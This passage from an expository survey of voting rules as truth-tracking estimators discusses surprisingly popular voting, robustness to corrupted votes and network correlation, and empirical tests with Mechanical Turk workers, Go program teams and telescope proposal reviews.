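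A single accuracy for each voter is not enough if mistakes depend on which pair is being compared. In the thousand-vote example, all voters draw their votes from the same probabilities, so they are equally accurate and weighting them by accuracy changes nothing. Correcting the majority for c over a would require knowing that voters tend to get this pair wrong.

In practice, we have to estimate the voters' skills. One way is to give each voter test questions with known answers, but short tests are unreliable. A voter who answers all ten questions on a test correctly has an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight. Among 1,000 voters with a true accuracy of 0.6, about six would do this by luck, and they would decide every later vote on which they agreed. Adding one right and one wrong answer to every voter's record reduces the lucky voters' estimated accuracy to 11/12 and their weight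 to 2.4, which is still about six times the correct weight for an accuracy of 0.6.

When the correct answers are unknown, we can estimate voters' skills from how often they agree. Suppose the voters answer many two-option questions, and each voter is equally accurate whichever option is correct. For voters i and j with accuracies p_i and p_j, the proportion of agreements minus the proportion of disagreements should then be (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1). If an expert has accuracy 0.9 and two other voters each have accuracy 0.6, this difference is 0.16 for the expert paired with either of the others, and 0.04 for the other two paired together. Multiplying the expert's two differences and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2p-1 for the expert, so p is 0.9.

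However, p could also be 0.1. The accuracies 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 produce the same agreements, so we cannot tell from the votes whether the group tends to be right or wrong. The usual solution is to assume that it tends to be right, but this assumption fails when majorities are misled. The estimates are also imprecise. With 100 questions, the standard error of each agreement figure is about 0.1, more than twice the 0.04 that we need to measure. And if several voters rely on the same bad source, they agree often and therefore look skilled.

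### Asking voters to predict the other votes

Surprisingly popular voting, which Dražen Prelec and colleagues introduced in 2017, can overrule a misled majority without separate information about voters' skill. Each voter answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The method picks the answer that is more common than voters predicted.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but many people think so. Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if it were the capital, and that 60% say yes although it is not. If voters know these two percentages but not which situation they are in, each should predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. The average prediction is above the actual 60%, so "yes" is less popular than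 predicted and "no" is more popular. The method therefore picks "no".

With more than two possible answers, the method gives each answer r the score

V(r) = f(r) × the sum over all answers s of g(s|r)/g(r|s),

where f(r) is the share of voters who answer r, and g(s|r) is the average share that those voters predict for s. If voters reason correctly from the same prior beliefs, Bayes' rule makes g(s|r)/g(r|s) equal to P(s)/P(r), where P(r) is the average vote share of r over all possible truths, weighted by their prior probabilities. The shares P(s) add up to 1, so the sum is 1/P(r). The score is therefore the actual share of r divided by its expected share. If Philadelphia was equally likely to be the capital or not, the expected share of "yes" is 75%. "Yes" then scores 0.60/0.75 = 0.8, and "no" scores 0.40/0.25 = 1.6.

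Applying Bayes' rule a second time shows that, in a large electorate, V(r) is proportional to the probability that someone who reports r assigns to the true answer. The true answer therefore wins if the people who report it give it a higher probability than the people who report any other answer do, even if its supporters are a small minority and doubt their own answer.

When the possible answers are rankings, the surprisingly popular method is closely related to modal ranking. If all rankings are equally likely beforehand and the noise treats the alternatives alike, every ranking has the same expected share. Dividing by that share then changes nothing, so the surprisingly popular ranking is the most common one. The predictions help only when people would favour some answers whether or not they were true, as they favour Philadelphia because it is well known.

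The method also depends on voters having a good idea of how others will answer. If voters in the Philadelphia example predicted on average that only 55% would say yes, "yes" would be surprisingly popular and would win.

Predicting the share of every ranking is impractical, since even four alternatives have 24 possible rankings. Hosseini and colleagues instead asked for a single predicted ranking or top alternative, and applied the formula to each pair of alternatives. They used two fitted parameters to turn these predictions into numbers. They chose as winner the alternative that won the most corrected comparisons, which is Copeland's rule with corrected results in place of majorities.

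They tested this on 720 online participants and 60 questions, each asking for the order of four countries by population, four films by box-office earnings or four paintings by auction price. On average, the participants' own votes were about as inaccurate as random guesses, and so were their predictions of other votes. Combining the two gave much better results. When participants ranked all four alternatives and also predicted the most common ranking, surprisingly popular voting was more accurate than plurality, Borda, Copeland, minimax and instant-runoff voting, both for the winner and for the whole order, even though the standard rules had three times as many votes. Asking for a more detailed prediction helped more than asking for a more detailed vote. The error rates appear to include the 15 questions used to fit the two parameters, but two parameters leave little room for overfitting.

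In *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024) handled longer lists by showing each of 432 participants only five of 36 alternatives at a time. One version of their method corrects the ranking of each small set and then merges the rankings, while the other merges the votes before correcting each pair. Both came closer to the true order than standard rules such as Borda, Copeland, minimax and Schulze.

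The design of this study makes the result hard to generalise. The researchers used the true order to choose the sets, so that neighbours in a set were always six places apart. For example, one set contained the alternatives truly ranked 1st, 7th, 13th, 19th and 25th. Sets overlapped only when their positions differed by multiples of six, so no chain of comparisons linked the 1st alternative to the 2nd. Any method that orders those two must use their places within different sets, which are informative only because the researchers spaced the sets evenly. The standard rules had the same advantage, so the comparison between methods is fair, but somebody who does not know the true order could not build such sets.

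Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models*, analyse a population in which experts and non-experts have different levels of Mallows noise around the same true ranking. They give a condition under which the true ranking scores at least twice as high as any other. With four alternatives and non-experts at phi = 0.8, the condition requires about 7% of voters to be experts if the experts have phi = 0.1, and 23% if they have phi = 0.3. The number of votes their guarantee requires grows slightly faster than m!, as expected from the link with modal ranking. Under further assumptions, correcting each pair of alternatives separately can reduce this to the order of m^2.

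In simulations with only 1% experts, surprisingly popular voting needed fewer votes than Copeland's rule. These simulations did not involve misled majorities, though, because in the Mallows version of the model even the non-experts are right more often than not about every pair. With enough votes, Copeland's rule would also find the true ranking. The experiments with human voters are better evidence that surprisingly popular voting can correct errors that more votes would not remove.

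### Votes correlated through a network

All of these methods can be overconfident if voters influence one another. In the social-network model of Procaccia and colleagues, where voters average noisy estimates from their conversations, the rule for counting the votes does not use the network or the weights that voters give to each conversation. Which rules are accurate in the limit depends on whether all the estimates are equally precise:

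| Rule | Equally precise estimates | Unequally precise estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-majority consistent rules | Accurate | Accurate |
| Modal ranking | Accurate | Can fail |
| Borda | Accurate | Can fail |
| Plurality | Can fail | Can fail |

Modal ranking does worse than majority rules here because unequal precision can stop the true order from being the most common vote without making any majority wrong. Modal ranking is still the more robust of the two under independent distance-monotonic noise, so neither kind of robustness implies the other.

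These results require voters with many conversations not to rely too heavily on a few of them. For a voter with d conversations, the squared weights must sum to at most gap^2/(8 × sd^2 × ln d), where gap is the smallest difference in quality between two alternatives and sd is the largest standard deviation of the estimates. If gap and sd are equal, a voter with 100 conversations can give one of them up to about 14% of the total weight and divide the rest evenly among the others.

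The conversations must also be independent of one another, which is a stronger assumption. Suppose instead that each voter starts with an opinion. One central voter averages everyone else's initial opinions, while everyone else copies the central voter's initial opinion. A million copied votes then contain only one person's judgement, and no rule that treats voters alike can do better than that judgement. Someone who knew the network could ignore the copies and use the central voter's final ranking.

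### Corrupted votes

Some votes may not be honest reports. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (Liu and Moitra, 2021) studies votes drawn from a Mallows model after an adversary has read all of them and replaced a share ε with votes it chooses.

Pairwise majorities remain correct when an adversary changes some of the votes, provided voters are accurate enough. In a large electorate, a share p of honest voters correctly order two alternatives that are adjacent in the true ranking, so the adversary must change a share p-1/2 of the votes to produce a tie. This is 10% of votes at p = 0.6 but only 1% at p = 0.51. No rule for finding the true best alternative can tolerate more corruption, because an adversary who changes a share p-1/2 of the votes can make the electorate look the same whichever of the top two alternatives is best. If the adversary changes a smaller share, the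 true best still beats every rival, and every Condorcet-consistent rule elects it if there are enough votes.

When phi is close to 1, a typical vote puts each alternative about 1/(1-phi) places from its true position, and a few corrupted votes can reverse many close majorities at once. Liu and Moitra therefore aim to recover the whole ranking only approximately. They measure the error by squaring the number of places each alternative is misplaced, adding the squares and taking the square root. For ε below 10%, their method keeps this error within a constant times ε × ln(1/ε)/(1-phi). The bound does not depend on the number of alternatives, and no method could improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor.

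One method estimates the average position of each alternative and sorts the alternatives by it. If no votes were corrupted, this would be the Borda ranking. To limit the influence of corrupted votes, the method starts from a rough ranking and works out how much honest votes should vary around it. It uses that expected variation to improve its estimate of the average positions, sorts the alternatives again, and repeats the process with the new ranking.

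The guarantee requires on the order of (m/ε)^2 votes, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 alternatives (m = 100) and 5% corruption (ε = 0.05), this is about 4 million votes. The error bound also allows the truly best alternative to be ranked several places too low, so the method is less useful for choosing a winner.

Methods that look at only a few alternatives at a time cannot achieve this accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 alternatives, p = 0.51, and the true ranking is divided into 500 separate pairs of neighbours. An honest vote orders about 255 of these pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of 11. If the adversary replaces 2% of the votes with rankings that reverse all 500 pairs, the expected result on every pair is almost exactly a tie, since 0.98 × 0.51 ≈ 0.5. The corruption cannot be detected from the count for any single pair, but it is obvious in the complete rankings, because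 the corrupted votes agree with one another on all 500 pairs, while two honest votes agree on only about half.

Liu and Moitra prove a general version of this. They compare a ranking with the one obtained by swapping its first and second alternatives, its third and fourth, and so on, and choose phi so close to 1 that each swap changes the probability of a vote very little. If we see only K alternatives from each vote, an adversary who controls a share ε of the votes can make the two rankings indistinguishable. The error can therefore grow with the square root of the number of alternatives. Complete votes combine weak evidence from hundreds of pairs, which makes the two rankings much easier to tell apart. Kemeny, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze discard this evidence even when voters submit complete rankings, because they use only the totals for each pair, which don't show which judgements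 came from the same voter.

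## Tests on votes whose right answer is known

The accuracy results so far assume a noise model. Researchers can avoid this assumption by asking people questions with known answers and counting how often each rule picks the right answer from their votes, with noise that comes from real voters.

### Sorting puzzles and pictures of dots

In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rank four objects at a time. In one task, the workers ranked 8-puzzles from fewest to most moves needed to solve them. An 8-puzzle is a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and a gap, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. In the other task, the workers ranked pictures from fewest to most dots.

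Both tasks had four levels of difficulty. The puzzles in a set needed d, d+3, d+6 and d+9 moves, with d equal to 5, 7, 9 or 11, and were harder to rank when d was larger. The pictures had 200, 200+x, 200+2x and 200+3x dots, with x equal to 9, 7, 5 or 3, and smaller differences were harder to see. Each level had 40 sets of objects, and about 20 people ranked each set, which gave about 3,200 rankings per task.

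The researchers drew ten votes at a time from these rankings and applied plurality, Borda, Kemeny, minimax (which they call maximin) and an estimator that assumes normally distributed errors in perceived quality. The rules missed the true best in roughly 10% to 50% of elections, depending on the difficulty. Borda was consistently among the worst rules at finding the true best, sometimes by a statistically significant margin, while plurality was never the worst.

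Plurality and minimax made clearly more mistakes in the whole ranking than the other three methods, which performed about equally well. This is not surprising for minimax, since it is not pairwise-majority consistent.

The results for the winner contradict the researchers' own simulations of Mallows votes and votes with normal errors, where plurality was consistently the worst rule and Borda nearly always the best. Mao and colleagues conclude that these noise models do not reliably predict how rules perform on human votes. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the rules' relative performance rather than from comparing the votes with the models' probabilities.

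There are also only 40 sets at each level. If a rule is right on 70% of all possible sets, its accuracy on 40 of them has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Comparing rules on the same sets reduces this problem, but drawing more samples of ten votes from those sets does not. An earlier version of the study, *Social Choice for Human Computation*, reported that more intricate rules significantly outperform basic ones. The 2013 paper replaced it and corrected an error in how Kemeny's rule broke ties. Ties are common enough with ten votes that the way a rule breaks them affects the results.

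### Careful first choices

Plurality may have done well because people choose their first place more carefully than the others. In an extreme case with four alternatives, 40% of voters would put the true best first, 20% would put each of the others first, and everyone would order the remaining three at random. The probability of a vote would then depend only on which alternative it puts first, so the plurality winner would be the maximum likelihood estimate of the best alternative.

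Other rules also count the lower places, which are random. The true best beats any given rival by 60% to 40%, the same 20-point lead it has in first places, but the pairwise count includes many random judgements. To distinguish the true best from a rival as reliably as plurality does, a pairwise majority needs about 1.7 times as many votes and Borda needs about 1.5 times as many. Under Mallows noise at p = 0.6, however, plurality needs up to 1.8 times as many votes as a pairwise majority.

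The workers' votes cannot have been this extreme, because Borda and Kemeny would not have beaten plurality on the whole ranking if the lower places had been random. A milder version is plausible for the puzzles, since a person may be able to solve a five-move puzzle mentally while 11-move and 14-move puzzles look equally scrambled. The reason it would happen with the dots is less obvious, since neighbouring pictures always differ by the same number of dots.

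This is hard to settle with the public data. PrefLib's *Mechanical Turk Dots (00024)* (2014) combines the 40 sets at each level into a single file of 794 to 800 votes. If most voters are misled about only one set, the combined majorities can still all be correct, and the problem will not be visible in the file.

### Questions where the majority is often wrong

The voters in *SP-Rank*, who ranked countries, films and paintings, did much worse. The researchers scored Borda, Copeland and minimax against the true order. The scores are Kendall correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs, and -1 if they agree on none. These are the scores from the votes alone when participants gave complete rankings and also predicted the most common ranking:

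| Order to recover | Borda | Copeland | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each set of four | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Within each set of five | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All 50 items, from sets of four | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| All 36 items, from sets of five | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

A score of 0.14 means that 57% of pairs are in the right order. The score is probably this low because the average voter was wrong about many of the pairs. A shortage of votes does not explain it, since each set of four had about 40 voters on average in each answer format, and the majority would have been right about 90% of the time if each voter had ordered every pair correctly with probability 0.6. For sets of four, the three rules' average score was 0.35 for countries, 0.15 for films and -0.10 for paintings, so the pooled rankings of paintings were slightly worse than random guesses.

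Within the sets, choosing a different rule hardly helps, and the rules do well only when they also use the participants' predictions of other votes. On the whole lists, minimax seems to do far better than Copeland, although both are Condorcet-consistent. Minimax probably does not make better use of the votes, since its score stays between 0.36 and 0.42 in every answer format, even when participants named only a favourite. Most pairs of items also never appeared in the same set, so the way a program handles missing comparisons and ties may affect the result more than the rule does.

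The researchers also fitted a Mallows model with separate noise levels for experts and non-experts, simulated votes from it, and refitted the model to those votes. The second fit came within 3% of the original noise level for experts but was off by 37% for non-experts. This tests whether the parameters can be recovered when the model is true, not whether the participants' votes follow the model.

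### Teams of Go programs

*Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* (Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues, 2014) studied votes by computer programs that play the board game Go. At each turn, several programs rank the possible moves, and a voting rule picks one. Such programs make errors because their methods for evaluating a position are imperfect and because they search partly at random, so the same program can choose different moves in the same position.

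The noise model has two stages. In a given position, a program first draws a biased ranking of the moves from a distribution centred on the true ranking. It then draws its vote from a second distribution centred on the biased ranking. The members of a uniform team are copies of one program and share a biased ranking, whereas each member of a diverse team has its own.

Suppose there are three moves and both stages are Mallows noise with p = 0.6. A single program names the best move 37% of the time. As we add copies of it, a Condorcet-consistent rule becomes increasingly likely to elect the move at the top of their shared biased ranking. That move is the best one only 47% of the time, so the team's accuracy never exceeds 47%. In a large diverse team, the best move beats the second best by 52.4% to 47.6% and the worst by 54.5% to 45.5%, so accuracy tends to 1. The convergence is slow, since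 the team needs about 1,200 members to order the top two moves correctly 95% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues prove a general version of this for a fixed set of alternatives. Under mild conditions, even the best uniform team errs in at least a fixed share of positions, no matter how large it is or which voting rule it uses, provided the rule treats all alternatives alike. As a diverse team grows, its accuracy approaches 100% under every Condorcet-consistent rule and under plurality, Borda and other positional scoring rules.

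For Condorcet-consistent rules, it is not enough that each stage gets every pair right more often than not. The paper gives an example in which a noise model returns the true ranking abc with probability 0.51, bac with probability 0.09 and cba with probability 0.40. Every pair is in the right order at least 51% of the time. But if both stages use this model, a vote puts a above b only when one of three things happens:

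- The biased ranking is abc, and the second stage keeps its top two in order (0.51 × 0.51).
- The biased ranking is bac, and the second stage reverses its top two (0.09 × 0.49).
- The biased ranking is cba, and the second stage reverses its last two (0.40 × 0.40).

These probabilities add up to 0.464, so b beats a. It also beats c, with 56% of the votes, so in a large team b is the Condorcet winner and every Condorcet-consistent rule wrongly selects it. The theorem rules this out by placing a stronger condition on the first stage. For any two positions in the biased ranking, any two alternatives must be at least as likely to fill them in the right order, with the better one higher, as in the wrong order. The example violates this condition because a and b take second and third place in the wrong order 40% of the time and never in the right order.

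To test the theory, the researchers created many variants of Fuego, a strong Go program, by randomly changing its settings. Teams of variants played 1,000 games on a small board against the original Fuego, which was stronger than any single variant. Under plurality, two-member teams won about 35% of games and five-member teams about 40%, whether diverse or uniform. With 25 members, the diverse team won 57% and the uniform team 45.9%. Each uniform team consisted of copies of one randomly chosen variant, so this result describes the average uniform team, not the best one.

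The researchers also compared plurality with Borda, minimax, Copeland and the harmonic rule, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Fuego normally returns only one move, so they first ranked the moves by how often it had explored each one during its search. Plurality won the most games with these rankings, which suggests that the lower positions contained little useful information.

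They then ran each program ten times on the same position and ranked the moves by how often it chose them. With these rankings and a diverse team of five, all four other rules did better than plurality, clearly for Borda (p < 0.007) but less so for minimax (p = 0.06). So plurality's advantage disappeared when the lower places became more informative, as we would expect if carelessly ranked lower places also explain its success with the puzzles.

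These games are a less direct test than the dots because nobody knows the true ranking of the moves. Winning is only a proxy for choosing good moves, and one bad move can lose a game. With 1,000 games, the standard error of a winning rate is about 1.6 percentage points, so the experiment could not reliably detect small differences between minimax and Copeland.

### Choosing a rule by how well its results agree

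*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* proposes choosing the rule whose rankings agree best across random halves of the votes. It also tests whether this agreement indicates accuracy. The researchers simulated electorates of 100 voters and 100 items, where each voter ranked ten items. They generated the votes with Mallows noise and with the Plackett-Luce model, which fills the places of a vote by successive random draws, like List and Goodin's noise model. Under both models, rules with more agreement also came closer to the true ranking. Under Mallows noise, Kemeny's rule did best on both measures.

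Kemeny's rule did less well on real reviews of proposals for the ALMA radio telescope in Chile. Reviewers ranked ten proposals each, with 1,635 reviewers in one round and 1,729 in another. The rankings computed from two halves of the reviews agreed about equally well under Borda, the Plackett-Luce estimator and a positional scoring rule optimised for the data, but notably less well under Kemeny's rule.

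This may be weak evidence about Kemeny's rule itself, because the researchers used the best ranking that a search could find in 15 minutes, which may not have been a true Kemeny ranking. The data are also very sparse. Each reviewer in the first round compared ten proposals, which form 45 pairs, so the reviewers made 73,575 comparisons in total. The 1,635 proposals form over 1.3 million pairs, so at most 5.5% of the pairs were compared. The simulations had 4,500 comparisons for 4,950 pairs.

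The researchers also applied the method to 25 US municipal elections with between 2,477 and 262,312 voters. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave the same ranking for both halves in all ten random splits, but which rule did so varied between elections. Nobody knows the true ranking of the proposals or the candidates, so neither test shows whether the rules whose rankings agreed most often were the most accurate.

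The argument for the method is statistical. If two independent samples give estimates X and Y, the average of (X-Y)^2 is twice the variance of the estimate. Among estimators that are right on average, the one whose estimates agree most closely is therefore the most accurate. This does not hold for estimators that are wrong on average, because both estimates can share the same error.

In the earlier thousand-vote example, choosing the rule whose winners agree most often between random halves of the votes would select plurality, even though plurality elects d, the truly worst alternative. Alternative d has 450 first places against 220 for a, the true best, so plurality elects d in both halves practically every time. Kemeny's rule elects a in both halves about 99.5% of the time. Comparing whole rankings would select Kemeny's rule instead, because plurality orders b and c differently in the two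 halves in nearly a quarter of splits.

We can limit the damage by choosing only among Condorcet-consistent rules. The paper proves that any method of picking a rule then produces a Condorcet-consistent result, because all the available rules elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. The same holds for pairwise-majority consistency.

Raising an alternative in some votes can change which rule the method picks and so lower that alternative in the result, even if none of the rules would do this on its own. The paper proves that every method has this problem if it treats voters alike and responds symmetrically when every vote is reversed.

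### How often real polls have a Condorcet winner

Condorcet-consistent rules can elect different winners only when there is no Condorcet winner, which is uncommon in large polls. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* cites a 2024 study by Andrew Myers, who runs an online ranked-voting service. Of the service's non-political polls with at least 10 votes, 83% had a Condorcet winner, as did 98.8% of those with at least 300 votes. Some of the polls without a Condorcet winner may have had ties instead of cycles.

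Cycles also seem to be rare in politics. According to Electowiki, a database of 189 ranked US elections from 2004 to 2022 contains only one cycle, in a 2021 Minneapolis city council election, and the dominance of two parties may partly explain this. *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* examines 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and finds no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them.

In polls like those in Myers's larger group, two Condorcet-consistent rules could therefore differ in accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points when choosing a winner. In the smaller polls, the difference could reach 17 points if the rules disagreed in every poll without a Condorcet winner and one of them was always right. These limits do not apply to whole rankings, where minimax and Kemeny's rule differed clearly on the puzzles and dots. They also do not apply to comparisons with Borda or plurality,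 which can reject a Condorcet winner.

A high frequency of Condorcet winners does not show that voters can identify the best alternative. If a very large number of voters rank three alternatives completely at random, the margins of a over b and a over c are approximately normal with a correlation of 1/3, so a beats both with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or 0.304. Alternatives b and c each have the same chance, so there is a Condorcet winner 91% of the time, but the winner is the truly best alternative in only a third of those cases.

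A Condorcet winner is even more likely when most voters share a mistake, as in the earlier example, where 60% of them wrongly ranked b above a.
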